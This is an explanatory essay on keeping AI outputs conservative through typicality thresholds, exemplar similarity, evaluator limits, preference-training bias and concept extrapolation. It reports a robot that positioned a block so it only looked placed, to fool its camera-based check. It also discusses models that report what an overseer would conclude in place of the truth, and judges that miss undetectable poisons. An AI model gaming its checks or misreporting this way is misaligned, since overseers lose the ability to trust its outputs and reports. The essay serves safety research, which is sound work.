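One way to set the threshold is to score each known instance against the others, as if it were new, and choose a value that nearly all of them reach. For example, with summed similarity and $c = 1$, the two sandals at 1 and 2 and the two boots at 8 and 9 each score about 0.37 against the other three, so a threshold of 0.36 accepts all four. It also accepts new shoes up to 3.4 and from 6.6 to 10.3, but not the half-sandal at 5.

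### Absolute and relative scores

The score has to be absolute, so it can't be the relative similarity that exemplar models use for classification. For example, suppose category A has one exemplar at 0 and category B has one at 4, with $c = 1$.

| Candidate | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Relative similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.88 |
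| −20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000000004 | 0.98 |

The candidate at −20 resembles nothing anyone has seen, yet its relative similarity to A is the same as that of an exact copy of A's exemplar. Moving left from 0 shrinks both similarities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A threshold of 0.9 on relative similarity would reject the candidate at 1 and accept every candidate to the left of 0, however far away. Many image classifiers have the same weakness, because they divide a total probability of 1 among the categories they were trained on, even when an object belongs to none of them.

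Summed similarity can also mislead when the collection is large. A candidate with a similarity of 0.0001 to each of 10,000 screwdrivers gets a total of 1, the same as a candidate that matches one screwdriver perfectly and resembles no other. Dividing both totals by 10,000 leaves them equal, but requiring a minimum similarity to the nearest screwdriver separates the two candidates.

### Extra features and missing features

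If the score comes from the contrast model, whether a candidate passes can depend on the order of comparison. For example, let $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and let the prototype have seven features of equal weight.

| Candidate | Candidate compared to the prototype | Prototype compared to the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 features plus 2 unwanted extras | 7 − 0.8 × 2 = 5.4 | 7 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.6 |
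| Only 5 of the 7 features, no extras | 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.6 | 5 − 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 |

The candidate with unwanted extras passes a threshold of 6 only when the prototype is the subject, and the incomplete candidate passes a threshold of 4 only when it is the subject. A threshold calibrated in one order is therefore wrong for the other.

Even the safer order, with the candidate as the subject, penalizes an extra feature less than a missing one. An extra feature lowers similarity by $\alpha = 0.8$ times its weight, and a missing one by $\theta + \beta = 1.2$ times its weight, because a missing feature also reduces what the two things share. For a rule to accept a burrito without beans but reject one with ricin, ricin must therefore have more than 1.5 times the weight of beans. In the reverse order the multipliers are 0.2 and 1.8, so ricin must have more than nine times the weight.

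These differences matter mainly for scores that a program calculates. The order affects people's ratings so little that it should rarely change a verdict unless the candidate is close to the threshold.

### The best example and the cheapest one that passes

An AI could use typicality as a goal, by producing the output that scores highest, or as a constraint, by choosing freely among the outputs that pass a typicality test. These two uses fail in different cases.

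Suppose the known screwdrivers have shafts of 8, 10 and 12 centimetres, and similarity is $e^{-0.5d}$, where $d$ is the difference in length in centimetres. Shorter shafts are cheaper. An AI that maximizes summed similarity always makes a 10-centimetre shaft. An AI that minimizes cost but must keep summed similarity at or above 0.5 always makes a 5.8-centimetre shaft, the shortest the rule accepts. Raising the threshold to 1 lengthens the shaft to 7.2 centimetres. The constraint excludes a one-millimetre shaft, which scores 0.03, but everything this AI makes lies at the limit, where small errors in the score matter most.

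Maximizing a typicality score, unlike applying a threshold, relies on the score being accurate at its peak, so it can produce a caricature. If typicality rises with an ideal dimension, such as the height of a tree, a threshold doesn't prevent this either, because any tree taller than one that passes will also pass. The test then needs an upper limit on the score as well as a lower one, or a second requirement that the candidate be close to some real tree.

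A threshold on total distance also lets an AI concentrate all the permitted deviation in one property. Suppose an ordinary screwdriver differs from the prototype by 0.5 on each of 20 equally weighted properties. Any threshold that accepts it must also accept a screwdriver that matches the prototype on 19 properties and differs by the same total distance on the last one.

| Rule for combining differences | Distance of the ordinary screwdriver | Deviation it permits on a single property | Multiple of the ordinary deviation |
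|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| City-block | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sum of square roots | 14.1 | 200 | 400 |

The sum of square roots is the metric that can reproduce Tversky and Gati's coincidence effect, so in this respect a more accurate model of human similarity gives a weaker limit. This weakness is also a small version of the problem Russell described, in which a system pushes the variables left out of its objective to extreme values. A separate limit on each property would prevent this, but it would require listing the properties.

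### Judging causes instead of appearances

Raters can judge only what they notice. Let $z$ be the full state of a burrito, including its chemistry, and let $o(z)$ be what a rater sees of it. Every rating is then a function of $o(z)$. If a poisoned burrito and a safe one look the same, they get the same expected rating, and collecting more ratings doesn't help tell them apart.

The same gap can appear in robots. The roboticist Chelsea Finn reportedly described a robot that had learned to recognize when a block was in a slot. The robot then positioned the block to look, through its cameras, as if it were in the slot when it was far away. Adding information about the positions of the robot's joints apparently fixed the problem.

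Arbital's remedy is to draw the boundary around the causes of what the AI senses. The AI must then infer what objects exist and use them to measure how far a candidate is from the training burritos. It can exclude a burrito containing ricin only if its model of the world includes ricin and its distance measure gives ricin enough weight.

Getting the weight right is hard. Suppose ordinary burritos differ by about 1 gram in salt, while 0.0001 grams of some toxin would be lethal. If a gram of anything counts the same, a lethal dose adds only a ten-thousandth as much distance as an ordinary difference in salt. Dividing each difference by how much the known burritos vary on that property gives the toxin more weight. The known burritos don't vary at all in toxin, so the calculation has to divide by some smallest meaningful variation instead of zero. If that is 0.000001 grams, a lethal dose puts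 the candidate 100 units away, and an ordinary difference in salt puts it about one unit away.

But the same scaling also rejects a burrito with a harmless new spice, such as cumin, if none of the known burritos contained it. People who know about cumin and ricin could say which new ingredient matters. Ordinary similarity ratings may not reflect that knowledge, because Rips's participants ignored differences in variability when they judged similarity.

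Raters could instead read a full list of ingredients, and they would presumably rate a burrito with ricin as a very poor example. The AI would then have to honestly report what it knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training can guarantee such honesty. In one example, an engineer trains an AI to say whether code is correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. The AI might learn to report whether the code is correct, or it might learn to report what the engineer would conclude. Both policies score perfectly in training, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

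They prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training, then training that rewards only behaviour may produce the second kind of AI, even if the feedback was perfect. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that performs optimally on that feedback will reproduce them. The first theorem establishes only a risk, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the AI and favour honest mechanisms over others. But it does mean that accurate ingredient lists for burritos a laboratory has checked don't guarantee an accurate list for one containing a poison the laboratory can't detect.

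People can also rate how typical an AI's proposed process for making something is, as in conservative planning. If an AI's recipe included ricin, a rater could notice that cooks don't normally add it, even without knowing that it is a poison. Someone can also check purchase records without trusting the AI's account. Rating processes may therefore be more useful for safety than rating finished products, although an ordinary process can still use a contaminated ingredient.

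### Ordinary things that do harm

Even perfect knowledge of a burrito's contents leaves the difference between typicality and safety. These examples illustrate how the two can vary independently.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A bean burrito in a wheat tortilla, for most people | The same burrito, for someone with coeliac disease |
| Atypical | A burrito in a tortilla dyed blue | A burrito that contains ricin |

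A typicality threshold rejects the blue tortilla along with the ricin, and it accepts the wheat tortilla regardless of who will eat it. In some categories, a stricter threshold favors more harmful items. For weapons, it would accept a gun and reject a hammer.

The protection a threshold gives also depends on how the AI chooses among the candidates that pass. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are harmful, and the threshold rejects nine of those and a fifth of the harmless ones. That leaves 793 candidates, one of them harmful. An AI that picks at random now does harm once in 793 attempts, on average, instead of once in 100. But if the AI picks whichever candidate scores best on its objective, and the harmful one does, it will choose that one every time. A separate test for harm would help most with dangerous candidates that people consider ordinary, because no typicality threshold is likely to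 catch them.

### Annotators who prefer typical text

Many language models already go through a kind of unintended selection for typicality. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who make these judgments favour typical text, and argues that this preference makes the trained models' responses less varied.

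Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. They measured typicality by the average log-probability per word or word fragment under a base model, which has learned only to predict text. When the first response's typicality minus the second's rose from one standard deviation below zero to one above, the chance that raters found the first more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. The fitted weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

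This evidence has two limits. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, so some of the preference may be for clear writing, which base models also tend to assign high probability. And a base model's probability isn't a human typicality rating. Reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences, may have a similar bias. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models and found that more frequent words tended to get higher scores in all ten when the prompt was about the "best", and in seven when it was about the "worst".

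Zhang and colleagues then work out what the bias does to a model. Suppose the reward for response $y$ is its true value $r(y)$ plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, $p(y)$. Suppose also that training penalizes departures from the base model with strength $\beta$. The best the trained model can do is to give each response a probability proportional to

$$p(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

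If several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. For example, if $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then $\gamma$ is 3, and base probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The fitted weights don't give $\gamma$ directly, because they apply to an average over the words of a response, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

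Zhang and colleagues measured how the diversity of poems changes across successive versions of one open model, Tulu-3. They define diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the embeddings of poems written for the same prompt.

| Version of the model | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 20.8% |
| After training on preferences | 10.8% |

The larger drop in diversity came when the model was learning to imitate example answers, and preference training then roughly halved what was left. A bias in people's preferences can't explain the earlier drop. Other models behave differently. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models'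 outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues kept diversity at around 30% after preference training, about two thirds of the base model's level, by asking models for five responses with a probability for each. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap, with models giving the same option more than 94% of the time on prompts where every option should have been equally likely.

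This sameness is a defect for a poet, and it isn't a reliable way to keep an AI that makes burritos conservative. Under the formula, an odd response beats an ordinary one if its reward is higher by more than $(\alpha + \beta)$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the ordinary one was. With the illustrative values above, a response that was a million times less probable under the base model still wins if its reward is more than 4.1 higher. A typicality threshold would exclude that response whatever its reward.

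A threshold can itself make an AI's outputs more alike if the accepted outputs become the examples for judging the next ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated rounds of learning in which a filter kept the samples closest to a reference. When each round's samples replaced those from the round before, the smallest group in the data disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost disappeared with 500. When new samples were added to the old ones, the group shrank but survived. If boots were rarer than sandals, a shoe-making AI that updated its standard this way could gradually stop recognizing boots as shoes. A fixed collection of examples made by people avoids that drift, though it will slowly go out of date.

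### Does a good learner need separate conservatism?

Christiano (2016), an AI alignment researcher, explains his doubts about separate work on conservatism by distinguishing two situations. In the first, the trainers hope the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intend, and he feels hopeless about that. In the second, a burrito is defined as whatever some identifier, a process that people can actually run, would accept given enough time. The AI earns reward when the identifier accepts its product. If the AI can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it can earn high reward by making things that fit it, so Christiano sees no need to add a preference for ordinary burritos.

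This works only if the penalty for failure is large enough. Suppose a standard burrito passes 99.9% of the time and a strange one 95% of the time, a pass is worth 1, and the strange burrito saves 0.1 in costs. With no penalty for failure, the strange burrito is worth 1.05 on average and the standard one 0.999. The AI prefers the standard burrito only if the penalty for each failure is more than about 1.04. A trainer can set such a penalty, so this adds a condition to Christiano's argument but doesn't refute it.

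The word "definitely" also blurs the difference between relative and absolute scores. A classifier can be almost certain that the candidate at −20 belongs to A rather than B, even though the candidate resembles neither. Christiano's agent would have to be certain of the identifier's verdict, and the agent's predictions have been tested least on strange candidates.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Christiano was assuming an identifier that nobody could tamper with and that would detect every unknown poison. He also suggested that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos is much simpler than defining an ideal criterion that covers every poison people could detect with enough computing power.

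Christiano answered that the key question is how powerful the judge must be. If it only has to be modestly more capable than the AI making the burritos, the problem is less worrying. The judge could check 1% of burritos at random and spend 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did, and it would still use only half as much computation in total. He thought this was probably the real situation but wasn't certain. He also accepted that just asking the judge to evaluate the burrito would not be enough, and called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

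The point about unknown poisons is the best reply to Christiano. If the judge has no test for a poison, "definitely a burrito" means only "certain to pass the judge", and a poisoned burrito can meet that standard. Friedl and colleagues' theorem strengthens the reply because it covers evaluators that were right about everything in training. A conservative rule based on composition could still reject the burrito for containing a molecule that no known burrito contained, even if nobody knew the molecule was poisonous.

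However, that defence applies only to rules about causes. If the same people rate typicality and judge the burritos, their ratings and verdicts miss the same poisons, so a threshold on the ratings adds little to Christiano's judge. Typicality is most useful as an independent check when it is based on measurements that the judge doesn't use.

### Extending a concept beyond its examples

Stuart Armstrong's alternative, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept when an unfamiliar case makes it ambiguous, while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) give the example of death in *Concept Extrapolation*. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, but modern surgeons can stop the heart without causing either. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart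 transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

A typicality threshold would protect the surgeons, since a patient who wakes up the next day is a very atypical example of a dead person. But an AI that used the threshold to prevent deaths would overlook unusual deaths too. Narrow concepts suit things an AI should make, but for things it should prevent, missing a real case can be the more harmful mistake, and extrapolation has a clearer advantage.

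In Armstrong's method, the AI first generates several goals that fit its training equally well, then either asks a person to choose or acts cautiously with respect to all of them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this method in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test, the coin could be anywhere.

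| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with some jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, after a person chose between the goals | 71.70% |

The person chose once between two images showing what each goal would count as success. The agent never received the game's reward in the new levels, but unlike the standard agent, it practised there for 100,000 steps with the chosen goal. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check why it works.

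More varied training can solve the same problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This approach requires correct rewards in cases where the two goals differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the same requirement for its own method and notes that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. Concept extrapolation needs less, but the AI must still encounter situations in which the features do not occur together. Armstrong told AXRP that unlabelled data, or the AI's model of the world, determines which of the many possible distinctions are worth considering.

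When nobody is available to choose, Armstrong suggests combining the candidate goals so that neglecting any of them greatly lowers the total score, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose an AI has ten units of resources, and each unit produces either one happy person or 100 videos of happy people. If it maximizes the average of the two counts, it makes only videos. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms, it spends five units on each. With no happy people, that sum would be negative infinity. Armstrong calls this kind of combination "more a placeholder than a full method", and accepts that it doesn't work well for goals that are strictly opposed.

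The two approaches can work together when the AI is deciding what to make. In Arbital's number example, suppose the AI considers three rules: all odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, and primes from 3 to 19. The number 7 fits all three, so the AI can go ahead, but 9 fits only the first two, so it asks. Typicality ratings could help it decide which of these unclear cases to ask about first. But if none of the rules it considers for burritos takes ricin into account, a burrito poisoned with ricin will fit them all, and the AI won't ask about it.
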